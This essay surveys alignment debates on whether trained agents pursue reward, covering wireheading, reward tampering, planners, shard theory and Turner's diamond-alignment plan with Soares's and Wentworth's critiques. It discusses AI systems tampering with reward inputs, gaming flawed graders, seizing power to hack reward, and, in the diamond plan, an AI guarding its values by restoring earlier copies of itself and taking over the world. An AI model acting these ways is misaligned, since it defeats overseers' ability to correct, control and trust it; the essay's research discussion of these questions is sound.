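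The coin example also shows a limit of the argument. When the coin is moved, an agent that simply runs right no longer reliably earns reward, but an agent that wants the coin still earns as much as one that wants reward itself. More generally, varied training rules out goals that only happen to correlate with reward, but it doesn't rule out the intended goal if the grader is accurate. Chan's conclusion therefore depends on imperfect graders as well as broad training, though real training often has both.

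In the discussion below Chan's post, a commenter claimed that agents must at least behave as reward maximizers in the situations they saw in training, because training selects for that. Turner disagreed, pointing out that agents trained by DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing video games, still died in those games, and that the chess program AlphaZero presumably doesn't play perfect chess. Turner also imagined a glitch that would give AlphaStar, a system trained to play StarCraft, a million points for performing 300 exact actions. AlphaStar would not perform that sequence in any realistic amount of time, so training would never reward it.

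If AlphaStar had a 90% chance of choosing each correct action after getting the previous ones right, it would complete all 300 actions in about one in 53 trillion games (0.9<sup>300</sup>). As with the litter robot's button, the size of a reward makes no difference to training if the system never discovers it.

Turner also suggested, without having checked the mathematics, that AlphaStar might settle on familiar strategies so quickly that even unlimited training would not be certain to find the glitch. This is possible in principle. If the chance of finding the glitch started at one in a million per game and shrank by 0.1% with each game, the chances over infinitely many games would add up to only one in a thousand. The convergence result in *Small steps no more* rules this out for softmax policy gradients in one-step problems, but it could still hold for long games and other algorithms.

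The StarCraft case refutes the general claim that training produces policies with the highest possible reward, even on the training tasks, but we can learn little from it about shortcuts that are easy to find. Chan also expected many of the worst exploration failures to be fixed by existing techniques such as large-scale pretraining, imitation of human examples and intrinsic motivation (extra reward for things like novelty). A system that starts with a great deal of human knowledge does not need random moves to find an exploit.

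Byrnes raised a different objection to Chan, arguing that programmers do not want reward hacking, so they act as an outer loop that adjusts training to keep selection from finding the global optimum. He imagined raising an AI in a "wirehead-proof crib" until it could recognize and avoid the situations that would addict it. This assumes that the programmers notice the problem and get useful feedback about it.

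Chan replied that intervening in training is also a form of selection. Stopping when a second measure of quality is high, he argued, in effect selects for the sum of the original reward and that measure. Turner answered that this is quite different from gradient descent, because no gradient flows from the second measure into the network. For example, picking the best of 12 training runs that differ only in their random starting points supplies at most log<sub>2</sub> 12, or about 3.6, bits of selection, while gradient descent makes vast numbers of small adjustments directed at the reward. Turner is right about the difference in strength, though even weak selection can favour a system that merely looks good on the second measure.

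Turner also gave rough odds in this discussion of about 2–5% that agents would end up basing their decisions primarily on a tight correlate of reward, such as the value in the reward register or an abstract representation of the reward function. He gave odds of about 60% that agents would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, so that they would choose more of it, other things being equal. He thought that people care about reward in this second sense, but said he felt confused about the human case and could easily change his mind.

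These odds are consistent with the essay, which denied only that agents would "intrinsically and primarily" value reward, but much less so with the impression its title leaves. A 60% chance that agents care somewhat about reward is enough to make tampering a practical concern, because a secondary desire can determine what an agent does when its other desires give it no reason to prefer one option over another.

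Chan thought it quite likely, but not inevitable, that AIs would by default seize power to hack their reward. He preferred a comparison from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in which treating reward as the optimization target is like Newtonian mechanics and treating it as a chisel that shapes the agent is like general relativity. The reward-as-target view is incomplete and sometimes fails, but it is a useful first approximation in most situations. Its accuracy depends on how many profitable exploits the agent can find.

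### Agents that plan

The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that the argument covers too few algorithms. A model-free learner must experience a reward, often many times, before its behaviour changes, whereas a planner can predict a reward it has never received and act to get it. Gwern expects planning to outperform learning from past rewards alone, and so expects training to favour planning.

In his scope note of September 2023, Turner conceded much of this about the essay's analysis. He still maintained that the lesson extends to some planners, and he and gwern continued to disagree over AlphaZero.

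AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game one branch at a time. Its predecessor AlphaGo chose the action to explore at each step by the rule

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\,\bigl[\,Q(s_t,a) + u(s_t,a)\,\bigr]$$

*Q* is the average estimated outcome of the positions the search has reached through that action, and *u* is a bonus for actions it has explored less. A neural network trained on the results of past games estimates the value of each new position. AlphaGo also played out simulated games to the end. AlphaZero dropped these playouts and relied on the network, except where the search reached a finished game.

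Turner argued that the complete system of network and search does not optimize for reward because most of its strength comes from the network's learned estimates. These might track something that used to go along with reward, such as capturing pieces. He accepted that a system that mainly searched on reward itself, as AIXI does, would have reward as its target. Gwern replied that the network is only a cache of approximate answers that saves the search some work. As the search expands, it relies less on these estimates and more on actual wins and losses. Tree-search programs were known for giving up pieces or territory to make victory more certain, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

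The litter robot shows how these positions differ. Suppose it plans with a learned evaluator that gives 1 to a binned can and 0.1 to standing beside the button, where it has never been. If the robot looks one step ahead, it bins the can. If it looks two steps ahead and its model correctly predicts a reward of 100 for pressing the button, going there is worth about 99 after discounting, so it goes to the button. Search depth can therefore determine whether the robot is guided by an old correlate of reward or by reward itself.

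Gwern is right about the limiting case of a deep search with an accurate model, and Turner is right that a shallow search can inherit the evaluator's mistakes. Neither point shows that AlphaZero would tamper with its score. AlphaZero searches only legal moves, and none of them overwrites the result, so Turner's test of reward without the task does not clearly apply to it.

Gwern's side of the argument also applies to the blueberry case. One commenter thought it bizarre to imagine an agent that can predict how a reward will change it but does not act on its prediction of the reward. They bet that EfficientZero, a planning system that learns its own model, would go for the blueberry. A reply pointed out that a planner can predict a reward and still choose actions using a learned value function that ranks that reward low. The bet was only a prediction, but it would be fairly easy to test.

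In October 2024 gwern argued that the essay's claim fails even within the scope of its note, because model-free training can produce a planner. gwern's example was a choice between two levers, only one of which pays out. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the payouts are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until it has had much more training. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can instead be trained with its past rewards as input and with the levers swapped from time to time. Even with its parameters frozen after training, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switching to the other.

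Bayes' rule shows why about five failures might be the right number. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 0.001. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before it, so each one multiplies the odds by four. Ignoring any further swaps, the odds after *n* failures are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times 4^n$$

This first exceeds 1 at *n* = 5. A network that has learned to change levers at that point acts on evidence about where the reward is now and is no longer just repeating the behavior that training strengthened.

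This is a strong objection to inferring that a policy cannot pursue reward because its training algorithm is model-free. It is weaker against the claim about values, because the network receives its rewards as inputs, which REINFORCE does not require, and the payout is the only thing the levers offer to want. Gwern also noted that a simple rule that counts recent rewards could replace the network after training. Behaviour that follows reward does not by itself show whether a system is planning, let alone whether it wants reward for its own sake. Gwern believes that large language models already plan in the relevant sense.

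### The algorithm's target and the policy's

One commenter liked much of the argument but objected that the title implies there is only one optimization target. The commenter recommended specifying whether a target is the algorithm's or the policy's, and avoiding the phrase "the agent's target", since people use "agent" for both. Under this distinction, the claim that reward is not the optimization target is false for a policy gradient algorithm but may be true for the policy.

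The same ambiguity appears in biology. Evolution selects for genetic fitness even though people do not aim at it. The commenter thought Turner came close to mistakenly denying that reinforcement learning selects for reward when he criticized researchers for describing it as reward maximization.

The objection corrects the title but leaves most of the argument intact, because the essay's claim about values was always about trained policies. The commenter also argued that a sufficiently intelligent policy will know what reward is, because it understands machine learning and its own situation, and this point does affect the argument. The essay had said that reward does not "magically" create and reinforce thoughts about reward, which the commenter found unfair to the other side. Turner agreed that intelligent policies would have the concept of reward and changed "magically" to "automatically".

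The remaining question was whether such a policy would want reward for its own sake or only as a means. The commenter argued that the two are not clearly separate, at least in people. If reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, that is some reason to think it could become a final one, unless the two kinds of value form by very different processes. People sometimes come to love money they first wanted for what it could buy. That example shows the change is possible, but not how often training would cause it.

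### What "reward" could refer to, and the search for theorems

The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted the essay's main claim in *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022), but denied that it makes wireheading unlikely. Gao considered an agent whose computer is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent could get a high reward by clearing the room as intended, altering the program that calculates the reward, overwriting the register that stores it, or making a transistor misfire. Gao argued that each of these outcomes is a physical fact that a policy could aim at, and that there is no separate thing called "reward" to aim at, so a policy can wirehead without having reward as its objective.

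A companion post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, describes another route, tampering with the inputs to the reward function. For example, the litter robot could hang a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera used to compute its reward. Training may favour this robot as much as one that cleans the room, or more if hanging the photograph is quicker, although neither robot has to think about reward.

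Gao argued that the likelihood of wireheading depends on how powerful the training algorithm is, how easy wireheading is, and which policies the algorithm tends to find first. He expected a sufficiently powerful algorithm to select policies that wirehead. He thought people often avoid wireheading because their reward circuitry is much less sophisticated than the rest of the brain, so the rest of the brain can keep temptations out of reach, although addiction shows that this sometimes fails.

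A commenter on Gao's post responded that an algorithm can reinforce only what happens. When a program contains an if-then branch, the gradient reflects only the branch that ran, not how the other would have done. Updates therefore depend on the existing policy, however strong the algorithm is.

Gao replied that this assumes a weak algorithm. A stronger one might use its own world model to choose which policies to try, or steer an agent towards addictive experiences that the agent did not recognize as such. This is a fair point about possible algorithms, but ordinary policy gradient methods sample from the current policy and do neither. Gao's analysis therefore shows that an agent can wirehead without desiring reward, but how likely this is in present systems still depends on exploration.

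Another reader noted an exception for planners whose designers define reward in terms of the contents of the planner's world model. Such a planner judges tampering by the results it predicts in the world. The robot would foresee a high number in the register and a dirty room, and the dirty room would count against the plan. This removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function, provided that the model represents the room correctly and the planner actually pursues the reward as defined.

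In October 2024, a LessWrong user asked for proofs or experiments showing under what conditions agents optimize reward. Ideally, these would cover finite training or explain why an infinite limit is a good approximation. If capable agents do optimize reward, developers would need far more secure reward functions. The replies were mostly examples and arguments. One person cited best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model produces several answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This procedure does optimize the score, but the selection happens outside the language model, so it is not evidence about the language model's motives.

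A cognitive neuroscientist who had studied dopamine argued that people do optimize for reward, but badly, and that a more capable planner would do it more accurately. A critic objected that very rational people still give up pleasure for what they value most. The existing convergence proofs do not settle this disagreement, because they concern which actions a policy ends up taking, and the same actions can serve different goals.

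The nearest thing to a formal result about goals is *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. It considers an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observations, such as a large reward that people send when they are satisfied with the world. The agent might conclude that its goal is to satisfy them, or that its goal is for the reward to be sent. If *W* is the hypothesis about the world and *M* the hypothesis about the message, and both predict the same observations *D*, Bayes' rule gives

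$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(W\mid D)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(W)}$$

More data of the same kind will never change the relative probability of the hypotheses. The paper argues that no observation can refute the hypothesis about the message, and that this gives the agent an incentive to intervene in how its reward is provided.

The data do not refute the hypothesis about the world either, so the outcome depends on prior probabilities and on the value of each action under each hypothesis. The agent in the paper also treats reward as information about a goal it is already trying to achieve. Turner asked whether training by policy gradients would produce such an agent, and the result assumes that it would.

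## What does shard theory say about how values form?

Shard theory is Pope and Turner's account of what trained agents would come to want, whereas "Reward is not the optimization target" mostly argued about what they would not. Pope and Turner worked the theory out first for people, arguing that human development is the only process we have seen reliably produce agents that care about things in the real world and, at least sometimes, about each other. Their September 2022 post proposes that human values form as a few crude reward circuits strengthen particular ways of thinking and acting, rather than being written into the genome as an elaborate set of drives. On this account, each way of thinking or acting has most influence in situations like the ones in which it formed.

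### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner make three assumptions, which they regard as fairly mainstream. One is that people learn most of what is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from scratch. Genes may determine its large-scale layout, but the local connections between neurons start out more or less random, like the parameters of an untrained neural network.

Pope and Turner also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense and think next and adjusts itself when a prediction fails, so experience supplies the correct answers. They think this process builds a world model, an internal representation of what is where and what would happen if the person acted.

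Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Genetically fixed circuits in the brainstem and midbrain produce reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and routines that led to the reward, making them more likely in similar contexts. They take no position on which algorithm the brain uses to do this.

On AXRP in June 2023, Pope qualified this picture. He said that genes specify some parts of the brain much more fully than others, and that they probably give infants a tendency to look at faces, which affects what infants learn later. He also described learned reinforcers, which the September post had set aside. A dog that always hears a sound before a treat eventually finds the sound rewarding. A person's rewards can therefore change with experience, even if the original circuits stay the same.

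### Why the genome cannot point at a learned concept

If people learn their concepts from scratch, genes are limited in a way that Turner had described in July 2022. He compared genes to programmers who want an AI to value trees. The programmers might write a rule that counts the trees in the AI's world model, but before training there is no world model, and they cannot tell which circuits will come to represent trees. Similarly, genes contain no information about where in the brain the concept of death will form. Turner inferred that they cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. The same reasoning applies to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's status.

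The senses are different because the nerve cells behind the eye and on the tongue are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector of cute faces to the retina and have it trigger reward.

Concepts might still form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could target them by location. Turner replied that people who are blind from birth develop a very different arrangement of brain areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. This counts against only one mechanism. Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought, then raised this to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, because a new training method called gradient routing seemed able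 to control roughly where in a network particular things are learned.

An experiment that Pope described on AXRP shows how genes might get around the problem. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water from it, although they had never been rewarded for doing so.

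Pope, following Byrnes, proposes that genes build a predictor for the taste of salt. During the rat's life, this predictor learns which things in the rat's world model come before the taste, including the sprayer. When the body lacks salt, an inherited rule makes whatever the predictor has picked out attractive, so the genes don't have to specify where the rat will store its concept of a sprayer.

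So the July 2022 argument suggests that ready-made detectors of abstract concepts are unlikely, but it doesn't rule out inherited mechanisms that find those concepts indirectly. Pope accepted this and said he was not arguing that people are born blank slates. He suggested that genes might influence how religious someone becomes, for example by affecting how rewarding they find awe.

### From a reflex to a shard

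Pope and Turner explain how a value forms with a story, which they describe as speculation, about a baby and a pouch of apple juice. In the story, the baby has an innate circuit that produces reward when her taste buds detect sugar and she is hungry. She picks up a pouch within easy reach, sips from it and gets a reward. After this happens several times, she develops a reflex to move her arm towards a pouch when one appears in the centre of her visual field. She can't yet look for juice behind her, because nothing in her brain represents juice that she can't see.

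Meanwhile, self-supervised learning is giving her a rudimentary world model. Suppose this model represents a juice pouch behind her, and she happens to turn around. She sees the pouch, and her existing reflex leads her to grab it and drink. The reward strengthens both grabbing the pouch and turning around when she believes there is juice behind her. Over many episodes, her behaviour comes to depend on where she thinks the juice is as well as on what she sees.

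Planning develops from the same learning processes. The baby has already learned to predict the effects of her own movements, so reward can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". Other rewards strengthen other habits, and these can conflict. If she turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice, she may get neither, so learning also favours settling on one plan.

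Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding. The baby's habits around juice raise the probability of plans that her world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and they may lower the probability of other plans. Together these habits make up her juice shard. They define a shard as a set of contextually activated computations that similar past reinforcement events have produced. A component of a shard, such as the reflex to grab a visible pouch, is a subshard.

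The "context" that activates a shard consists of the signals its circuits receive from the rest of the brain, so a thought about juice could activate the juice shard even when no juice is present. Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions, including a weakness for doughnuts, and admit that this is broader than ordinary usage.

In an example from CHAI, friendship can develop in a similar way. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke.

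### Why the shard attaches to juice

Pope and Turner argue that the baby comes to value juice, rather than the firing of the sugar circuit that produces her reward, because of what her brain was computing when the reward arrived. Her decisions used the concept of juice, for example in the belief that there was a juice pouch behind her. No rule of the form "if this will set off the sugar circuit, do it" figured in those decisions, so they think credit assignment probably would not strengthen or create one.

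Pope and Turner also use shards to restate the argument about wireheading in "Reward is not the optimization target." Their example is a person who developed a juice shard as a baby. As an adult, she can predict that she would drink less juice if a wire stimulated her reward circuit, so the juice shard makes her less likely to choose the wire.

The claim about credit assignment does not hold in general for policy gradients, as Turner acknowledged in his November 2022 correction. Whether it holds for the brain depends on the brain's learning algorithm, which the theory does not specify.

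The order in which people learn things also supports the argument. A child has a concept of juice years before she has a concept of a reward circuit, so by the time she could want reward as such, she already has other values that influence whether she pursues it. Pope and Turner offer this as a conjecture, and they accept that some shards form around pleasant experiences. The conjecture, like the essay's argument, is harder to apply to pretrained language models.

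### Drowning children, electric shocks and sunflowers

Pope and Turner support the theory mainly by using it to explain known facts about people. They begin with the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning nearby. Most people would save the child even if it ruined their shoes, but few would donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. According to shard theory, people learned to help children mostly in face-to-face encounters, perhaps because inherited circuits reward the sight of a smile. The resulting shard is most active when a child is visible and less active when people merely know that a distant child is in danger.

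Pope and Turner explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments similarly. Many of Milgram's participants followed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Pope and Turner suggest that parents and teachers had reinforced obedience in the participants since childhood, and that an authority figure and an official-looking procedure activated the shards this reinforcement had formed. Changes to the setting greatly altered how many people obeyed, as one would expect if obedience depends on context. But Pope and Turner say they could not have predicted the rate of obedience.

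To show that the theory can't explain just any behaviour, its proponents invent a false claim, that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. They can think of nothing in a normal life that would reinforce this timidity, so the theory predicts no such shard. One reader replied that sunflowers might stand for nature, and that people could have learned to be timid in nature. The reply shows that the test is weak, because nobody has a full record of anyone's past rewards. A supporter can usually imagine a history that would produce a real behaviour, and overlook histories that could produce a made-up one.

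A fairer test would be to predict an unfamiliar behaviour from a known history of rewards. Pope and Turner mention a result from an experiment on pigeons that seems to count against their theory. The experiment concerned the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. They respond that no theory neatly fits the whole literature on biases, and that they may have applied their own theory wrongly.

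### The program for AI

Artificial networks are better for testing such claims because researchers can control and record their rewards. By September 2022 people were using the name "shard theory" for both the account of human values and a research program about AI, and Pope and Turner complained of the confusion. The account of human values makes claims about the brain that neuroscientists and geneticists can check. Researchers in the AI program asked which values a network learns from which sequence of rewards, and hoped to use the answer to train networks to have the values their designers want.

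In *Shard Theory*, an August 2022 overview of this program, David Udell expected a simple learner in a varied environment to pick up many values at once, one for every feature that it can represent and that brings some extra reward. He contrasted this with predictions that the learner would end up with a single arbitrary goal or would always pursue reward.

The program also implied that partial success would be worthwhile. Udell thought that if an AI acquired some human values among many strange ones, the human values could bargain for a share of what the AI eventually does, and that even a small share of the future would be valuable. But he wrote that the scientific work was "yet to be done" and that the attempt would probably fail.

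Turner later said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake, because it didn't yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction about an agent trained in mazes where the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. He expected the agent to learn one tendency to go right and another to approach red things. In new mazes, it would then go towards red squares if any were visible, and right otherwise.

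On AXRP, Pope gave a further reason for modelling AI training on human development. Suppose someone wants to copy a painting without knowing which of its qualities matter. A photograph reproduces its appearance accurately, but a second painter will also reproduce some of the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Pope thinks we are similarly unsure what our values consist of, so repeating the process that produced them is the best way to capture the parts we would forget to specify. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera gives much finer control over the things one can measure. Pope answered that the comparison fails there, because alignment has no equivalent of the camera, and that deep learning, which he thinks resembles human learning, is the only method that has got AI systems to do much.

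### Chan's nine theses

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, whose selection argument is covered in the previous section, broke shard theory down into nine theses. He was not a member of the group and warned that he might be misrepresenting the theory in places. For each thesis, the table separates what Chan accepted or called uncontroversial from the bolder part.

| Thesis | Common ground | Bolder claim |
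|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards | Researchers need more detailed models of what goes on inside agents | Shards are the right unit for those models |
| 2. Shards care about things in the world model | Capable agents have world models | Few shards aim at sensations or reward |
| 3. Shards bid for plans | Reinforcement learning shapes an agent's internal workings | It does so by training shards to influence a planner |
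| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent wants | Trained agents need not pursue reward | The mismatch is so large that it is a mistake to think of them as maximizing reward |
| 5. Agentic shards take control | If the theory is right, agents become more goal-directed over time | They do so because strategic shards push out the others |
| 6. Values depend on the path of training | Early experiences can affect final values | The effect is large, and the design of the network matters little |
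| 7. Rewards can reliably shape final values | Some sequence of situations and rewards would produce the values we want | Researchers can find such a sequence |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | The line between inner and outer alignment is not clean | Researchers can shape good values without solving either problem separately |
| 9. The theory describes people well | Chan left this to experts on the brain and mind | Human values come from simple rewards and general learning |

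In thesis 5, an agentic shard is one that pursues a specific goal strategically in every context. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from a sweet shop. The shard for sweets then stays inactive, gets no reinforcement and gradually loses influence. Chan illustrates this with a toy agent that chooses which shard to follow, with probabilities given by the softmax of the shards' logits. If two shards start equal and reinforcement raises one logit by 3, the probability of following the other shard falls from 50% to about 5%.

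Chan's simplest example for thesis 6 is a learner that begins with low expectations of every action and always takes the one it rates highest. Once any path brings it a reward, it repeats that path forever, even if a better one exists. This dependence on which path is rewarded first makes thesis 7 harder to satisfy. Training can shape values reliably only if its effects are predictable, and they might vary with small accidents such as the network's random starting point.

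Goal misgeneralization, in thesis 8, means competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, like the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. Supporters of shard theory did not deny that this can happen, but they hoped that a flawed reward function could still produce good values in an agent that doesn't pursue that function, much as a chisel can shape a statue without resembling it.

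Some of the theses could be true even if others are false. Thesis 4, which restates the essay's claim, could be true of a network that contains nothing like a shard. Chan also noted that the claims about AI could hold even if thesis 9 is false, though he thought this would badly damage the theory's credibility.

### Other models of an agent

Economists and many alignment researchers model an agent as maximizing a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes in one consistent order. An agent made of shards can want different things in different contexts. Udell's *Shard Theory* gives the example of someone who dislikes their own selfish streak and turns down a top law school because they expect it to make them more selfish. This choice is puzzling if the person's utility function is fixed, but makes sense if their other shards are acting to keep the selfish one from growing. Udell didn't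 reject utility functions, but thought that a full ranking of outcomes is too large for a brain to store and that shards are a compressed version of one. If the shards negotiated perfectly with each other, the whole agent would behave much like a utility maximizer.

Most shards are much simpler than the subagents in theories that treat a person as a group of rational agents, each pursuing its own goal. Pope and Turner estimate that the typical shard is only as much of an optimizer as a thermostat or a bacterium, and they deny that each shard has its own world model. Udell described the larger shards as more independent and clever enough to scheme against each other. The two accounts are compatible if simple shards can grow into sophisticated ones, but neither explains in detail how that happens.

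Byrnes's learning and steering model is the theory closest to shard theory. It divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small, mostly inherited part that steers it. According to Chan, the steering part contains social instincts and drives such as disgust, while in shard theory genes supply only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. After Byrnes responded, Chan called this comparison imprecise. The two theories had also become more similar by the time of Pope's AXRP interview, since an inherited rule that finds salt through a learned predictor is a form of steering.

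### What the theory left unspecified

In December 2022, shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. The loose definition refers to past reinforcement, so in principle an observer needs the training history as well as the finished network. Even then, it is unclear where one shard ends and another begins. Turner regarded a "family shard" as a convenient name for many influences with a similar origin, which don't all favor the same actions. LessWrong's topic page on shard theory describes shards as computations that circuits in a network carry out. But a network need not contain separate circuits for separate values. It could classify its situation and then produce a single response, or all its parts could contribute to every decision.

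The theory also doesn't say how bids combine. One natural reading is that each shard adds to the logits of the actions it favours:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\sum_i c_i(s)\,b_i(a)\Bigr)$$

Here *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is shard *i*'s bid for action *a*, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is how active the shard is in situation *s*. Suppose the baby can drink her juice alone, go to her mother without it, or take the pouch to her mother. Her juice shard bids 2, 0 and 1.5 for these actions, and a shard for her mother's company bids 0, 2 and 1.5. If both shards are fully active, she takes the pouch to her mother 58% of the time and chooses each of the other actions 21% of the time. If she has just eaten and her juice shard is half as active, the chance that she drinks alone falls to 14%.

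Chan's toy agent, which picks one shard and takes the action that shard ranks highest, gives a different result. When the two shards are equally strong, the baby drinks alone half the time and goes to her mother without the juice the other half. She never chooses the compromise, because neither shard ranks it highest. Two researchers who agree on which shards an agent has could therefore still disagree about what it will do.

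Pope and Turner say little about the planner that receives the bids. They think human planning is more like a greedy search, which extends whichever partial plan currently looks best, than like AlphaZero's tree search. In their view, shards largely determine which plans look good, based on what the world model predicts. They don't specify how many plans the search considers or how far ahead it looks, although the litter robot's choice between the bin and the button depended on that.

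It is also unclear how the reward circuits produce some penalties. A person who sends a drunken text may later feel embarrassed, and this seems to act as a penalty. By the theory's own argument, genes can't contain a detector for embarrassing texts, and Pope and Turner say they don't really understand where the penalty comes from. Udell was similarly puzzled that people get better with age at learning from old mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no new penalty. If the circuits that assign credit are simple and fixed, greater understanding should not improve them. He suggested that older people might be better at choosing which memories and thoughts to dwell on, but considered this only a partial explanation.

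## What did critics find wrong with shard theory, and what replies did they get?

Shard theory left so much unspecified that critics had little to examine until Turner applied it to a particular case. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022) gives a plan for training an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much easier to describe, but the plan still has to give an AI a lasting concern for something in the physical world. It would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone, so long as the AI went on to make diamonds. Turner invented many of the details, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from this kind of training.

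### A plan for an AI that values diamonds

A very large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, which should give it a concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

Next, the trainers use policy gradients to reward the robot for approaching diamonds. They sometimes swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching those. Turner expects the updates to connect the network's concept of a diamond to its existing routine for approaching things, since this is a small change to what the network already computes. At this stage the robot doesn't know that it is being trained, so it can't behave well just to keep training from changing its other values.

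The tasks then get harder, from chess to real mazes, and each one ends with the robot near a diamond. Shards for playing games, seeking power, pleasing people and getting reward also form, but diamonds are present at every reward, so the diamond shard grows most. The trainers also offer a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward the robot for taking the gamble. This strengthens the parts of the diamond shard that push for more diamonds.

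Eventually the AI understands its own training and predicts that caring less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds. It therefore guards against changes to that value, for example by restoring an earlier copy of itself. After taking over the world, it resolves the conflicts between its shards in what Turner calls a "values handshake", which merges them into a single utility function that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

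Turner listed five open questions. The first three were whether shard theory fits AI at all, how to ensure that an AI forms the concept of a diamond, and how to ensure that a shard forms around that concept. The other two were how the shard could survive competition from other shards and how it could survive changes in the AI's picture of itself, such as learning that it is a program on many servers and not a single robot. He thought researchers could already study how the concept and the shard form in existing networks.

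### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the diamond problem originated, replied a week later in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He first argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. If the trainers added tasks that require thought, the rewards would also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

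Turner replied that his curriculum included chess and mazes. He also suggested that reinforcement learning could make the robot better than the people it had imitated just by rearranging the skills it had learned from them, much as simple statistical formulas often outperform experts. Developers' success in improving pretrained language models with reinforcement learning supports his suggestion. But he agreed that goals unrelated to diamonds would form, so Soares's criticism is partly right.

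Soares also expected any diamond goal to splinter into a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being near diamonds. Turner asked why these goals would replace a concern for diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He accepted that the right shard might not form, and called this a primary way the plan could fail, but he thought fairly simple changes to training would probably prevent it. Researchers could settle this by training a network on Turner's swapped objects, then testing it on new objects that separate being a diamond from glittering or having a particular cut.

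Soares then argued that when the AI starts to reflect on its values, the outcome depends on how it resolves conflicts between them, and that the strongest urge does not always win. For example, someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but on reflection keep the unease and give up the mockery.

Turner answered that an agent whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any plan to become one that makes fewer. He thought the urge to mock would lose because it directly opposes other powerful values, whereas a shard for making diamonds would mostly compete with other shards for materials and energy. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen offered teenage nihilism as a counterexample to the idea that values protect themselves, but noted that the phase soon ends.

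A commenter under Soares's post objected more specifically that reflection is a kind of planning, so it might favour the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for seeking power or doing science. The AI might treat its other shards as people treat an urge to eat ice cream, which they can feel without believing that doing so is morally important. Another commenter suggested training the AI in reflection too, by rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds.

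Turner's reply works for an agent whose concern for diamonds already guides its decisions, including while it reflects. He still considered the general worry legitimate, and shard theory had no account of which shards survive reflection. To develop one, researchers would need to measure a system's competing tendencies, let it reason about them and revise its own goals, and see which tendencies remain.

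Soares's last objection was that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked how to build an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing, even with unlimited computing power, because the answer would teach researchers how to aim a mind at any target. Turner said he had never claimed to solve this, and he considered a pure diamond maximizer "anti-natural" and a poor choice of problem. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even from a person who can't explain how the resulting network works. The disagreement is about what researchers should be trying to learn, so no experiment could settle it.

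### Fakes that fool the trainer

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that most pieces of Turner's story were right, but that the plan had a fatal flaw. Trainers make mistakes, and if they sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, a shard for things that look like diamonds will earn more reward than a shard for diamonds. The robot would then learn to game the specification, and nothing in the plan would prevent it.

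Turner replied that early in training the robot has a concept of a diamond but has never encountered the trainers' labelling, so the diamond concept is easier to build on. Pope added that networks tend to memorize exceptions and rarely infer the hidden process behind them. Wentworth answered that the robot doesn't need to understand the trainers, since it would be enough to pick up any simple pattern in their mistakes. A network might well already have a single category for diamonds and good fakes, because people use both in similar jewellery.

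Pope expected the robot to acquire many shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond, so it might prefer cut stones to rough ones. Wentworth thought a shard's weight would grow exponentially with the amount of information about reward that it predicts correctly, so a few errors could decide the outcome. Turner expected a smoother relationship, in which occasional errors would only weaken the desired shard.

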